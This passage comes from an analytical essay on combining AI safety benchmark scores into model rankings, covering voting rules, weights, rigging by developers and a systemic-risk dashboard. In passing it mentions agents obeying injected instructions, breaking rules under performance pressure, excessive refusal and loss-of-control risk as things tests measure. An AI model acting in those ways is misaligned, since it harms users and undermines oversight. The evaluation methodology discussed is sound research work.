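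GPT-5 beats GPT-20B on two of the three attacks, GPT-20B beats Grok 4.1 on two, and Grok 4.1 beats GPT-5 on two. These majorities form a cycle only because of Grok 4.1's two narrow wins over GPT-5, by 0.28 and 0.32 points. It loses to GPT-5 by 37 points on the third attack, PAIR, which adapts to the model's answers. A publisher who treated gaps of less than a point as ties would find no cycle, and GPT-5 would come first. The table's columns are attack types rather than harm categories, so the example shows only that cycles can appear in safety tables.

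### Kemeny's rule and other repairs

Kemeny's rule picks the ranking with the smallest total Kemeny distance to the category rankings. The Kemeny distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of models that they order differently. Eberl and Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, call the rule "maybe the most prominent method" for combining rankings.

For Zhang and Hardt's three models, the totals are:

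| Ranking | Total disagreements |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 12 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 13 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 14 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 15 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 17 |

Kemeny's rule ranks the models 1, 2, 3, overriding the narrowest of the three majorities, model 3's win over model 1 by five tasks to four. If model 2 is removed, only that majority remains, and model 3 ranks above model 1. Kemeny's rule therefore violates IIA, as the average-rank rule does. When pairwise majority produces a complete ranking without ties, Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking.

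For the eleven-model table, ten different rankings tie for the smallest total (calculated from the published rates, with a tied category counting equally for both orders). Six put Qwen 3.5 Plus first and four put GPT-5.4 first, so the publisher needs a tie-breaking rule to name a winner.

The rule can also be hard to compute. A computer can search the roughly 40 million possible orders of eleven models, but finding the best ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. For that reason, *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) left the rule out of its set of eight voting rules for benchmarks.

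Their set includes the average-rank rule and several compromises, such as Copeland's rule, which orders models by majority wins minus majority losses. In the eleven-model table, Copeland's rule gives scores of 9 for Qwen 3.5 Plus, 8 for GPT-5.4, 6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, which resolves the inconsistent ties. The score depends on which models are included, so the rule also violates IIA, but apparently less often than average ranks do. Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark with 30 systems, added the others one at a time, and counted how often an addition changed the ranking. Over 50 runs, the ranking changed an average of 7.96 times under the average-rank rule, 2.76 times under Copeland's rule and never under the mean score.

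Plurality, which counts only first places, had fewer changes than the average-rank rule (5.26), but it left 25 of the 30 systems tied. Having that many ties can make a rule look stable.

### Regularities that prevent cycles

Gordienko and colleagues ask when pairwise majority meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain. They treat metrics as voters and study three kinds of regularity in the rankings. The same definitions apply to harm categories.

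Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be arranged in one line so that, in every ranking, models place steadily lower the farther they are from the top-ranked model in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues give an example with three models on MMLU's questions about human aging. GPT-4-1106-Preview was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest and GPT-4-0613 gave the shortest output. With GPT-4-0613 in the middle of the line, accuracy falls from GPT-4-1106-Preview to GPT-3.5 Turbo, speed falls in the opposite direction, and the ranking by length peaks in the middle. Pairwise majority then ranks GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 Turbo second and GPT-4-1106-Preview third.

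This structure prevents cycles because, among any three models, the one between the other two on the line never comes last, whereas in Condorcet's pattern each of the three models comes last in some ranking.

Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each ranking places all of one group above all of the other, even if the rankings disagree about which group is better. Suppose a suite tests two models with extensive safety training and two without any. Tests of harmful behavior might all place the trained pair above the untrained pair, while a test for needless refusals reverses that order. The rankings would be group-separable, however they ordered the models within each pair. When rankings are group-separable, at least one of any three models never ranks between the other two, which again excludes Condorcet's pattern.

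Distance restriction is much stricter. It limits the number of pairs on which any two rankings disagree, and the guarantee holds when the limit is one. The rankings must then be identical, except that one pair of neighbors may swap places. HELM's variants of exact-match accuracy come close to meeting this condition, since they differ only in how much extra text or formatting they allow.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings require an odd number of voters. With an even number, ties can be inconsistent, as they are in the eleven-model table. Gordienko and colleagues note that a publisher can give a category more weight by repeating its ranking, which preserves both structures. Counting one of four categories twice would give five voters.

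### What the HELM data show

Gordienko and colleagues then checked how often these structures occur in HELM's results for MMLU. They used six metrics and the 22 models with complete data. Four of the metrics measure accuracy, one measures running time and one measures output length. They formed 83 sets of models and 42 sets of three to six metrics. Each combination of model set, metric set and subject gives one profile of rankings, for a total of 198,702 profiles.

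Pairwise majority gave a complete and transitive ranking in 93.65% of these profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. Across the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of cases, satisfied group separability in 34.7%, and satisfied distance restriction in 13.2%.

The mix of metrics made a large difference. These are the percentages of profiles with each property when there are three metrics:

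| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

The overall figure of 93.65% is probably too optimistic for a safety suite, because many of the profiles contain nearly identical accuracy metrics and most of the model sets had five models or fewer. With nine models and four metrics, the majority ranking was transitive in 58.48% of profiles, compared with 0.033% for random rankings of that size.

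This also explains how the same data can contain cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. The search that found them covered all the models at once and used a partly different list of metrics. Reversals like the one Llama-2 caused on world history were also common under the average-rank rule. Adding one model to the 15 most accurate reversed the order of at least one existing pair in 44 of the 57 subjects.

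Tied scores made the structures less reliable. When Gordienko and colleagues broke ties at random instead of alphabetically, the share of combinations that were single-peaked on every subject fell from 40.9% to about 30.3%. This matters for safety tests on which many models tie at zero. The rankings also depended on the sample of questions. When they resampled the questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

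Results on OpenML, a collection of machine learning datasets, were less regular. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. The rankings were single-peaked on none of the datasets and group-separable on four. Majority rule still gave a complete and transitive ranking on 40 datasets, so neither structure is necessary for such a ranking, though either is sufficient.

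### Checking a safety table

Gordienko and colleagues recommend testing the structures first and using pairwise majority if one of them holds. If none does, the procedure continues:

1. Test pairwise majority directly, and report its ranking if it is complete and transitive.
2. If it isn't, check whether one model beats every other.
3. If no such model exists, find the smallest group of models in which every member beats every model outside the group. Report it as a shortlist, along with the conflicting comparisons inside it.

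Step 2 found a winner on 21 of the 40 OpenML datasets that had no complete ranking. Step 3 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set on 18 of the remaining 19.

Gordienko and colleagues did not test any safety suites, so it is unclear whether harm categories meet the conditions. The checks below, all calculated from scores in published safety tables, give mixed results.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists eight models' scores in four areas: system and operational risks, content safety, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. The rankings are single-peaked along the line Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Qwen3, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5-Air, DeepSeek R1. Pairwise majority gives a complete ranking with Claude 4.5 Sonnet first, although GPT-5 has the higher average (0.93 against 0.90). GPT-5 leads by a wide margin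 on system and operational risks, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet leads in two of the other areas and ties in the third.

*SSP-Bench* (2026), another evaluation of safety, security and privacy, reports unsafe rates in nine harm categories. The rankings of models by these rates are neither single-peaked nor group-separable. In three of the categories, GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Grok 4.1 form Condorcet's pattern, so majority rule over only those categories would produce a cycle. Over all nine, majority rule ranks Grok 3 above GPT-4o and GPT-4o above Grok 4.1, and it gives a complete ranking of seven of the models in the table, including these three.

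The eleven-model table meets none of the conditions. For example, Kimi K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B each come last among the three on one test, so the rankings can't be single-peaked. The procedure reaches step 3 and produces a shortlist of Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B. Each of the four beats all seven other models.

The shortlist seems more useful than any full ranking of the models in this table. The shortlisted models have similar AgentHarm rates, from 0.04 to 0.06, but their AgentDojo rates range from 0.50 to 1.00 and their ODCV-Bench rates from 0.12 to 0.36. Buyers can choose among them by whether they worry more about injected instructions or performance pressure. The shortlist excludes Grok 4.20, which has the lowest AgentDojo rate in the table, so it does not suit a buyer who cares only about that test.

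Regular rankings would be more likely if models differed mainly along a single line from cautious to permissive. Tests of harm would then favor the cautious end, and tests of needless refusal the permissive end. Some results fit this idea. *SABER* (2026), a study of coding agents, first ran 13 models on nine existing safety benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had unsafe rates near zero on most of them, but complied with only 32.2% and 53.6% of the requests in XSTest, which checks for excessive refusal. DeepSeek-V3 had higher unsafe rates and complied with 63.8%.

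But caution can't explain the conflicts in Li and colleagues' table, where Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest rate on ODCV-Bench but a rate of 1.00 on AgentDojo. Resisting injected instructions seems to be a separate skill from refusing harmful requests.

### Who could manipulate the ranking

Research on manipulation in social choice mostly concerns voters who misreport their preferences. Eberl and Lederer assume that each voter wants the final ranking to be as close as possible to their own, measured by Kemeny distance. A rule is then strategyproof if no voter can get a closer ranking by lying.

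In their example, five voters rank candidates a, b, c and d, one of whom truly prefers the order b, c, d, a. If everyone votes honestly, Kemeny's rule gives d, a, b, c, which disagrees with this voter on four of the six pairs. If the voter swaps b and c on the ballot, the result is c, d, a, b, which disagrees with the true order on three.

Eberl and Lederer prove that this problem goes beyond Kemeny's rule. With five or more candidates and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule can both treat all voters equally and rank one candidate above another whenever every voter does. The same holds with four candidates when the number of voters is divisible by four. They settled the smallest cases with a program that checks whether logical conditions can all hold together, and they verified the theorem in the proof checker Isabelle.

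The theorem applies to eleven models and four harm categories, but a category has no preferences to misreport. The developers are the ones who stand to gain, and they choose which models to enter and what to train them on.

Under the average-rank rule, a developer could improve a strong model's position by entering weaker variants of it. Suppose OpenAI wanted GPT-5.4 to overtake Qwen 3.5 Plus in the eleven-model table and entered variants with rates of 0.06 on AgentHarm, 1.00 on AgentDojo, 0.00 on InjecAgent and 0.25 on ODCV-Bench. Each variant would be slightly worse than GPT-5.4 on two tests and level with it on the others. It would push Qwen 3.5 Plus down a full place on ODCV-Bench but GPT-5.4 down only half a place on AgentDojo. Five such variants would put GPT-5.4 first, with a rank sum of 24 against 24.5 (calculated from the published rates), without any change in the existing models'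 test results.

Entering extra models cannot change the pairwise majority result between any given pair. A publisher who prefers average ranks could compare each model with a fixed panel of reference models, or limit how many models a developer may enter. A fixed panel would stop new entries from changing the order, but the choice of panel would still affect it.

Developers could also train on the test material. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a suite's tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. They assumed that training gives a perfect score on the chosen tasks and changes nothing else, which is generous to the cheater. These are the medians across the models in each suite:

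| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

They also proved that finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under the average-rank rule. That hardness gives little protection in practice, because they solved the problem exactly for both suites with standard software.

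A single test can change the ranking much more easily in a suite with four categories. Six of the ten models behind Qwen 3.5 Plus could each reach first place by average rank if it alone reduced its rate on one test to zero (calculated from the published rates). One of the six, Kimi K2.5, is currently near the bottom and would tie for first with a rate of zero on AgentHarm.

Mean win rate is thus the hardest of these four rules to rig by training on the tests, and the only one that a developer can influence by entering extra models. HELM Capabilities, a newer HELM leaderboard, moved from mean win rate to mean score in 2025. According to Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, its designers made the change because win rates depend on which models take part and react strongly to small differences in scores. The change removed the incentive to enter weak variants, but if the results for MMLU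 and BIG-Bench Hard generalize, it also made training on the tests more rewarding.

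## Averaging scores and what the weights assume

HELM Capabilities adopted the mean score. Arrow's theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input, so it doesn't apply to the mean, which uses the sizes of the scores. Unlike ordinal rules, however, averaging requires a reason to think that a difference of 0.10 in one harm category matters as much as a difference of 0.10 in another.

### Why averages escape Arrow's theorem

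Arrow's conditions carry over to scores with small changes. Universal domain requires a result for every possible table of unsafe rates, and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the order of two models to depend only on their own rates. The plain mean meets all five conditions. Every table has averages, and averages always form a ranking. A model that is strictly safer in every category has a lower average. The averages of Qwen 3.5 Plus (0.225) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.295) use only the eight rates in their two rows, so adding another model cannot reverse their order. No category is a dictator, since a large gap elsewhere can outweigh a small gap in any one column.

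According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Amartya Sen defended this richer input, arguing that a planner who ranks social alternatives by desirability may be justified in using comparable measurements of people's welfare, and may even need them. Arrow thought that comparisons of welfare between people were meaningless. The entry adds that using only preference orders may be easier to justify for voting than for evaluation. A safety leaderboard is a form of evaluation, so this distinction favors Sen's position.

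Sen also showed in 1970 that knowing the sizes of the scores doesn't avoid the impossibility if nobody can compare scores across categories. Suppose each category has its own arbitrary scale, like Celsius or Fahrenheit. A publisher could then replace every score $s$ in a category with $a + bs$, where $b$ is positive, and choose different values of $a$ and $b$ for each category. The ranking should stay the same after this change.

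Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS-120B have AgentDojo rates of 1.00 and 0.50. Replacing each AgentDojo rate $s$ with $0.63 + 0.26s$ turns these into 0.89 and 0.76, the rates of Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3.5 35B. Adding 0.06 to every AgentHarm rate and compressing the ODCV-Bench column makes the two pairs match on the other tests as well. A gap of 0.50 and a gap of 0.13 must then have the same effect on the result. Such a rescaling can turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order, so under IIA only the direction of each gap can matter. The rule is therefore ordinal again, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

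Unsafe rates are not entirely arbitrary, because 0 and 1 have fixed meanings within each test. But tests define unsafe behavior differently and vary in difficulty, so what a rate between 0 and 1 means depends on the designers' choices.

Some publishers try to make columns comparable by rescaling each one so that the safest model gets 0 and the least safe gets 1. Each model's score then depends on which other models are in the table. With all eleven models included, GPT-OSS-120B averages 0.186 and Claude Opus 4.6 averages 0.257. Without Grok 4.20, their order reverses, with GPT-OSS-120B at 0.298 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.281 (calculated from Li and colleagues' published rates). Grok 4.20's high AgentHarm rate had compressed the differences among the other models on that test. Fixing the endpoints before any model takes the test avoids this problem.

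### What each rule needs

How comparable scores must be across harm categories depends on the aggregation rule. One way to find out is to check which changes to the scoring scales leave the ranking unchanged.

Ranking models by a weighted mean requires comparable units across columns. Adding a constant to every rate in one column shifts every model's average by the same amount, so the columns don't need a common zero. Multiplying every rate in one column by a constant can change the ranking, because the mean depends on the size of gaps in one column relative to gaps in the others.

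The worst-category rule ranks models by their least safe category. It requires score levels to be comparable across tests, so the publisher has to know whether 0.40 on one test is worse than 0.30 on another. Applying the same order-preserving relabeling to every column leaves the ranking unchanged, because the sizes of the gaps don't matter. The rule resembles John Rawls's idea of judging a society by its worst-off members, but for harm categories the point is to stop good results from making up for a dangerous one.

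The geometric mean multiplies a model's $n$ rates together and takes the $n$-th root. Every rate must be above zero, and each column needs a true zero point so that ratios within it are meaningful, but the columns don't have to be comparable with each other. If a harder test draws five times as many unsafe responses from every model, all the geometric means rise by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. In the two-model example where a harder misuse test reversed the averages, the geometric mean puts model A ahead before and after the change.

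The next table applies the three rules to the eleven models, with places in parentheses (calculated from the published rates):

| Model | Plain mean | Worst category | Geometric mean without InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.225 (1) | 0.50 (tied 1) | 0.193 (tied 1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.235 (2) | 0.55 (3) | 0.222 (4) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.248 (3) | 0.50 (tied 1) | 0.269 (5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.295 (4) | 1.00 (tied 9) | 0.193 (tied 1) |
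| GPT-5.4 | 0.320 (tied 5) | 1.00 (tied 9) | 0.213 (3) |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.320 (tied 5) | 0.76 (5) | 0.352 (9) |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.335 (7) | 0.97 (tied 7) | 0.308 (7) |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.340 (8) | 0.89 (6) | 0.334 (8) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.368 (9) | 0.97 (tied 7) | 0.388 (10) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.378 (10) | 1.00 (tied 9) | 0.300 (6) |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.458 (11) | 0.74 (4) | 0.583 (11) |

Qwen 3.5 Plus is first or tied for first under all three rules. Claude Opus 4.6 ranges from a tie for first to a tie for last, and Grok 4.20 moves from last place to fourth under the worst-category rule.

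For ten of the eleven models, the worst category is AgentDojo. The worst-category ranking is therefore almost the same as the AgentDojo ranking, except that Grok 4.20 drops from first place because of its AgentHarm rate. The worst-category ranking reflects the difficulty of AgentDojo as much as it reflects the models. If a milder set of attacks had halved every AgentDojo rate, Grok 4.20 would fall from fourth to last under the worst-category rule. Claude Opus 4.6 would rise from fourth to third by plain mean, and the ranking by geometric mean would not change.

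The worst-category rule also uses only one number per model. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at 1.00, although their ODCV-Bench rates are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.45. Comparing the next-worst category when two models tie resolves every tie in this table.

The geometric mean must leave out InjecAgent because ten models have an unsafe rate of zero there. Over all four tests, those ten would tie for first with a geometric mean of zero, and Grok 4.20 would come last with 0.251 because of one unsafe case out of 50. Multiplying safe rates (one minus the unsafe rate) doesn't help, because the three models with an AgentDojo unsafe rate of 1.00 have a safe rate of zero and would tie for last however well they did elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.6 ties for first on the geometric mean of unsafe rates over three tests, but ties for last on the geometric mean of safe rates over four.

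A publisher can remove the zeros by adding a small constant to every rate, but then the constant affects the ranking. Over the four tests, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks ahead of Qwen 3.5 Plus when the constant is 0.01 and behind it when the constant is 0.10. The geometric mean seems a poor choice for suites on which good models often score zero.

### A weight is an exchange rate

A weighted mean gives model $i$ the score

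$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j s_{ij},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of category $j$ and the weights add up to 1. If category $j$ has twice the weight of category $k$, a rise of 0.05 in $j$ cancels a fall of 0.10 in $k$. People often describe weights as the importance of each category, but importance is vague. The exchange rate is more precise, and a reader can disagree with it.

It is clearer still when it counts unsafe answers instead of rates. One more unsafe answer in a category with $N_j$ test items raises the overall score by $w_j/N_j$. The number of unsafe answers in category $k$ that equal one in category $j$ is therefore

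$$\frac{w_j/N_j}{w_k/N_k}.$$

With equal weights on the four agent tests, one completed AgentHarm task (out of 50) counts as much as five successful AgentDojo attacks (out of 250) or 1.6 misaligned ODCV-Bench runs (out of 80). These ratios follow from the number of items Li and colleagues ran on each test, not from a judgment about harm.

Counting every answer equally is no more neutral, because 250 of the 430 items are AgentDojo cases, which gives AgentDojo 58% of the weight. Qwen 3.5 Plus stays first with 0.362, but Grok 4.20 moves from last to fourth with 0.446, and Claude Opus 4.6 falls to seventh with 0.611. These scores are calculated as if every model had completed all 430 items.

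The ranking under equal weights also depends on how the designers divide harm into columns. If the two prompt injection tests share a single weight, so that misuse, injection and misalignment each count for a third, Claude Opus 4.6 passes GPT-OSS-120B and comes third with 0.227, close behind Qwen 3.5 Plus with 0.217. If the suite keeps four columns but gives ODCV-Bench more than about 2.17 times the weight of each other test, Claude Opus 4.6 comes first. Someone who thinks an agent breaking rules under pressure is three times as bad as one obeying an injected instruction would choose a different model from someone who thinks they are equally bad, and the test results can't settle that disagreement. A publisher could limit how far apart the weights may be, which would rule out some of these rankings without fixing a single set of weights.

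A weighted mean also assumes that the exchange rate between categories stays the same at every score level, so a step from 0.00 to 0.10 counts as much as a step from 0.90 to 1.00. Yu and colleagues question this for some harms, noting that a model that fails twice as often on extremism prompts could do much more than double the damage, because some risks spread through social systems.

### Weights from how often users ask

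Yu and colleagues propose weighting each category by how often it comes up in real use. Their formula is

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence},$$

where prevalence is the share of real user queries that fall into the category. They take refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark built from government regulations and company policies, and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user interactions with a chatbot. Claude 3 Haiku, an older small model, gives these results:

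| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calibrated frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 0.0079 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 0.0593 | 0.0115 |

(The main text of the paper swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two categories. The figures here follow its appendix, which lists 20 models.)

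The refusal rates are close together, while the calibrated frequencies differ by a factor of about a thousand. Between self-harm and sexual content, the share of requests not refused differs by a factor of about 9, but prevalence differs by a factor of about 119, so the implied exchange rate between the two categories is about 119 to 1. Sexual content carries 86% of the total weight across the four categories (calculated from the published figures).

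According to Yu and colleagues, the reweighting preserves model rankings. That holds within one category, where the same prevalence multiplies every model's rate, but it can fail when the categories are added together. Claude 3 Opus is the third safest of the 20 models by the plain mean of the four rates, but fifth by the sum of calibrated frequencies, behind Llama 3 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro (calculated from the published rates). It does at least as well as both on self-harm, hate and violence, but it refuses 69% of the requests for sexual content, compared with 80% for Llama 3 8B and 70% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

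Among the weights that these publishers use, prevalence has the best empirical basis. It estimates how often typical users would get an unsafe response of each kind. Others can repeat the measurement, and it doesn't depend on which models are compared. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat has sampling bias, and a platform for schools would see a different mix of requests. Deliberate attackers also send a different mix than ordinary users do. For prompt injection, there may be no user request to count, because the attack comes from the data that the agent reads.

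They also suggest that benchmarks could sample prompts in proportion to real-world prevalence, which would make a simple pooled rate meaningful. Covering rare harms would then require a large test set. A test limited to the four categories above would need about 6,900 prompts to include 50 on self-harm (calculated from the published prevalences).

The larger problem is that frequency leaves out severity. A common and mild harm may matter less than a rare catastrophe, as Yu and colleagues say, and a ranking of general-purpose models by calibrated frequency would give almost no weight to help with biological weapons. They therefore extend the formula to multiply the failure rate by prevalence and by severity. Their worked example estimates the annual copyright liability of a platform with 1,000 daily users running GPT-4 Turbo:

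1. The model fails on 0.6% of adversarial copyright requests.
2. About 1% of queries are adversarial.
3. About 0.2% of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit or payment.
4. The platform handles about 3.65 million queries a year.
5. A typical award is $31,591.

The product is on the order of $10,000 a year. Several inputs are stand-ins. The 1% is the share of all queries that look like jailbreaks, used because no estimate exists for the share that also concern copyright. The award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which understates the expected loss when a few awards are enormous. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, the ordinary mean is about 13 times as high (calculated from the published cutpoints), which raises the estimate by the same factor.

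Yu and colleagues present the figure as an illustration and discuss an objection from the system safety researcher Roel Dobbe. He argues that such risk arithmetic may not suit AI systems, because their failures come from interactions between people and technology rather than random faults in components. They reply that the objection applies equally to nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety factors and qualitative analysis. That seems a good defense of using the estimates to decide which categories deserve the most attention. It doesn't help much with ranking models, because those near the top of a leaderboard often differ by much less than a factor of 13.

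Exposure weights can also change what a ranking measures. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental health crises, and weighted the results by severity and by each platform's estimated share of users. In scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the quality threshold in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because ChatGPT's assumed platform share was 59% and Claude's was 3%. A regulator deciding where to look first has good reason to use the burden figure, but a parent choosing a chatbot doesn't, because a model doesn't become less safe for one teenager when more people use it.

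### Severity weights and the search for stability

Li and colleagues found that only two of the 40 agent-safety tests they surveyed use severity-weighted measures. They give the example of a benchmark that counts an unnecessary notification the same as $10,000 sent to the wrong account. In Yu and colleagues' review, 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, but only 14 of them give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

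A more careful example comes from medicine. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2026) tested language models on 100 consultation cases, based on real questions from primary care physicians to specialists, and 1,000 variants of them. Three physicians independently rated each of 4,249 possible actions on a nine-point scale that combines appropriateness with the severity of harm. Recommending an action rated 1 counts as severe harm, and so does leaving out an action rated 9. Ratings of 2 and 8 mark moderate harm, and 3 and 7 mark mild harm. An action counts as severe only if all three physicians agree.

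The main score is a severity-weighted F1, which combines the share of a model's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions it recommended. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24, so one severe error counts as much as three moderate ones or 24 mild ones.

The three levels come from medical judgment, but Wu and colleagues chose the weights 1, 8 and 24 through a grid search. They compared the model ranking from each set of weights with those from neighboring sets on the grid, using Kendall's tau. This measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. They picked the lowest weights that reached a tau of 0.95, at which two rankings without ties disagree on about 2.5% of pairs of models.

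Searching for stable weights rules out rankings that collapse when a weight moves from 8 to 9, which would be hard to defend. But stability is a poor reason to believe the weights are right, because a ranking can be stable just because one level of severity dominates. As the weight on severe errors grows, the ranking approaches the order by severe errors alone, and raising the weight further has no effect. A search for stability therefore tends to favor lopsided weights.

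Searching for a stable weight can produce a bad ranking, as the eleven-model table shows. Suppose a publisher gives three tests a weight of 1 and searches for a stable weight on AgentDojo. The ranking stops changing once that weight passes about 10.7, so any higher weight counts as stable. That ranking puts Grok 4.20 first, although it has the highest unsafe rate on the other three tests (calculated from the published rates).

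Wu and colleagues' procedure is less exposed to this failure because severe harm does deserve more weight than mild harm, and taking the lowest weights that pass the threshold limits the drift toward extremes. But the search still uses the models' own results. If the publisher repeated it whenever new models joined, a newcomer could change the weights and reverse the order of two older models, a dependence that averaging was supposed to prevent. Keeping the weights fixed when models are added would solve this.

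A publisher who has already defended a range of weights on other grounds can, it seems, legitimately use stability to choose among them. It also seems legitimate to fix the weights first, then check the result by reporting how far the ranking moves when they change. Stability can't replace a judgment about how many mild harms equal a severe one. The physicians who rated the 4,249 actions could have made that judgment, which would have given the weights a medical basis.

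Readers who distrust the weights can instead use the share of cases in which each system's advice could cause severe harm, which Wu and colleagues also report for NOHARM. This measure requires defining severe harm but not weighting harms against each other. It ranges from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, compared with 37% for a hypothetical doctor who does nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

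### A dashboard that lets the reader choose

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) leaves some of the choices to the reader. Its Systemic Risk Index covers the four risks that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI puts first: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The index uses 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks to score 18 models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer behavior, and adds letter grades from F- to A+.

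Each item goes to the model in five altered forms. Four are light changes: different wording, a different level of formality, a different framing, and a follow-up that asks the model to reconsider. The fifth is a longer scenario with a system prompt, invented documents and workplace pressure. The dashboard's average view counts every altered form, while its worst-case view averages only the lowest score for each item.

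The worst-case view only prevents a model's good answers to one version of a request from hiding a bad answer to another. Unlike the worst-category rule, it still lets a model make up for a terrible score on weapons with good scores on manipulation.

Switching from average to worst-case scores lowers the scores by 15 to 37 points but has little effect on the order of the models. Only 5 of the 153 pairs change places (calculated from the published scores). In three of those pairs, the models' average scores are within four points of each other. The other two pairs involve Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same average score as Gemma 4 31B (72.4) but a worst-case score of 35.8, compared with 50.3 for Gemma. This difference matters because an attacker can keep rephrasing a request until one version works.

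The worst-case numbers need some caution because the lowest of five results is almost always below their average, even if a model's failures are random. A model that answers safely 90% of the time, independently for each version, would give five safe answers on only 59% of items. The altered items may also test something different from the originals. A human rater found that 83% of a sample of 96 alterations preserved the original harm, but only 67% did for harmful manipulation. A single alteration that doesn't preserve the harm can determine the minimum.

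The published average is the midpoint between the mean score on the four light changes and the score on the long scenario, so the scenario counts as much as the four light changes together. If all five counted equally, Qwen 3.7 Flash would rise from 13th place to 10th (calculated from the published scores, assuming that every item went through all four light changes). The heavier weight can be defended because the scenarios look more like real deployments, but it is still a choice that affects the ranking.

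The overall score seems to weight the four risk categories equally, judging by the totals that Emmerson and colleagues show for each company. Equal weighting decides some close comparisons, such as xAI's 59.6 points overall against 59.3 for the Chinese developer Z.ai. xAI leads by 10.1 points on cyber offense and 2.6 on weapons, while Z.ai leads by 6.7 on manipulation and 4.8 on loss of control. Giving loss of control slightly more than 1.25 times the weight of the other categories would reverse the order (calculated from the published scores). There is no obvious reason to treat ten points on cyber offense as worth exactly ten points on manipulation.

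The dashboard also lets readers decide how much a model's capability should count against it. It combines the safety score $s$ with a capability score $c$ from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general benchmarks, in a weighted geometric mean:

$$\text{score}(w) = s^{1-w}(100 - c)^{w}.$$

At $w = 0$, the result is the safety score alone. At $w = 1$, it depends only on capability, and the least capable model ranks first. The idea of penalizing capability is sound, because an unsafe answer from a more capable model can do more damage.

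The geometric mean is a questionable way to express this idea, because $100 - c$ has no true zero. It reaches zero at an index score of 100, which is the top of a scale that the index's designers chose and can revise. Shifting the scale can change how a geometric mean ranks models, although multiplying it by a constant cannot. Suppose one model has a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50, and another has scores of 52 and 20. At $w = 0.5$, the second model is ahead by 64.5 to 63.2. If a new version of the index lowered both capability scores by 10 points, the first model would be ahead by 69.3 to 68.4, although neither model had changed.

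Emmerson and colleagues defend their choices on grounds of transparency, since readers can change the settings and see what happens. They asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and rate statements about it from 1 to 5. Twenty gave a 4 or 5 to the statement about understanding what the score represents, 15 to the one about being encouraged to check other settings, and only 10 to the one about understanding what the score does not represent. The participants were a convenience sample, and they rated their own understanding, so the study can't show whether they read the rankings correctly.

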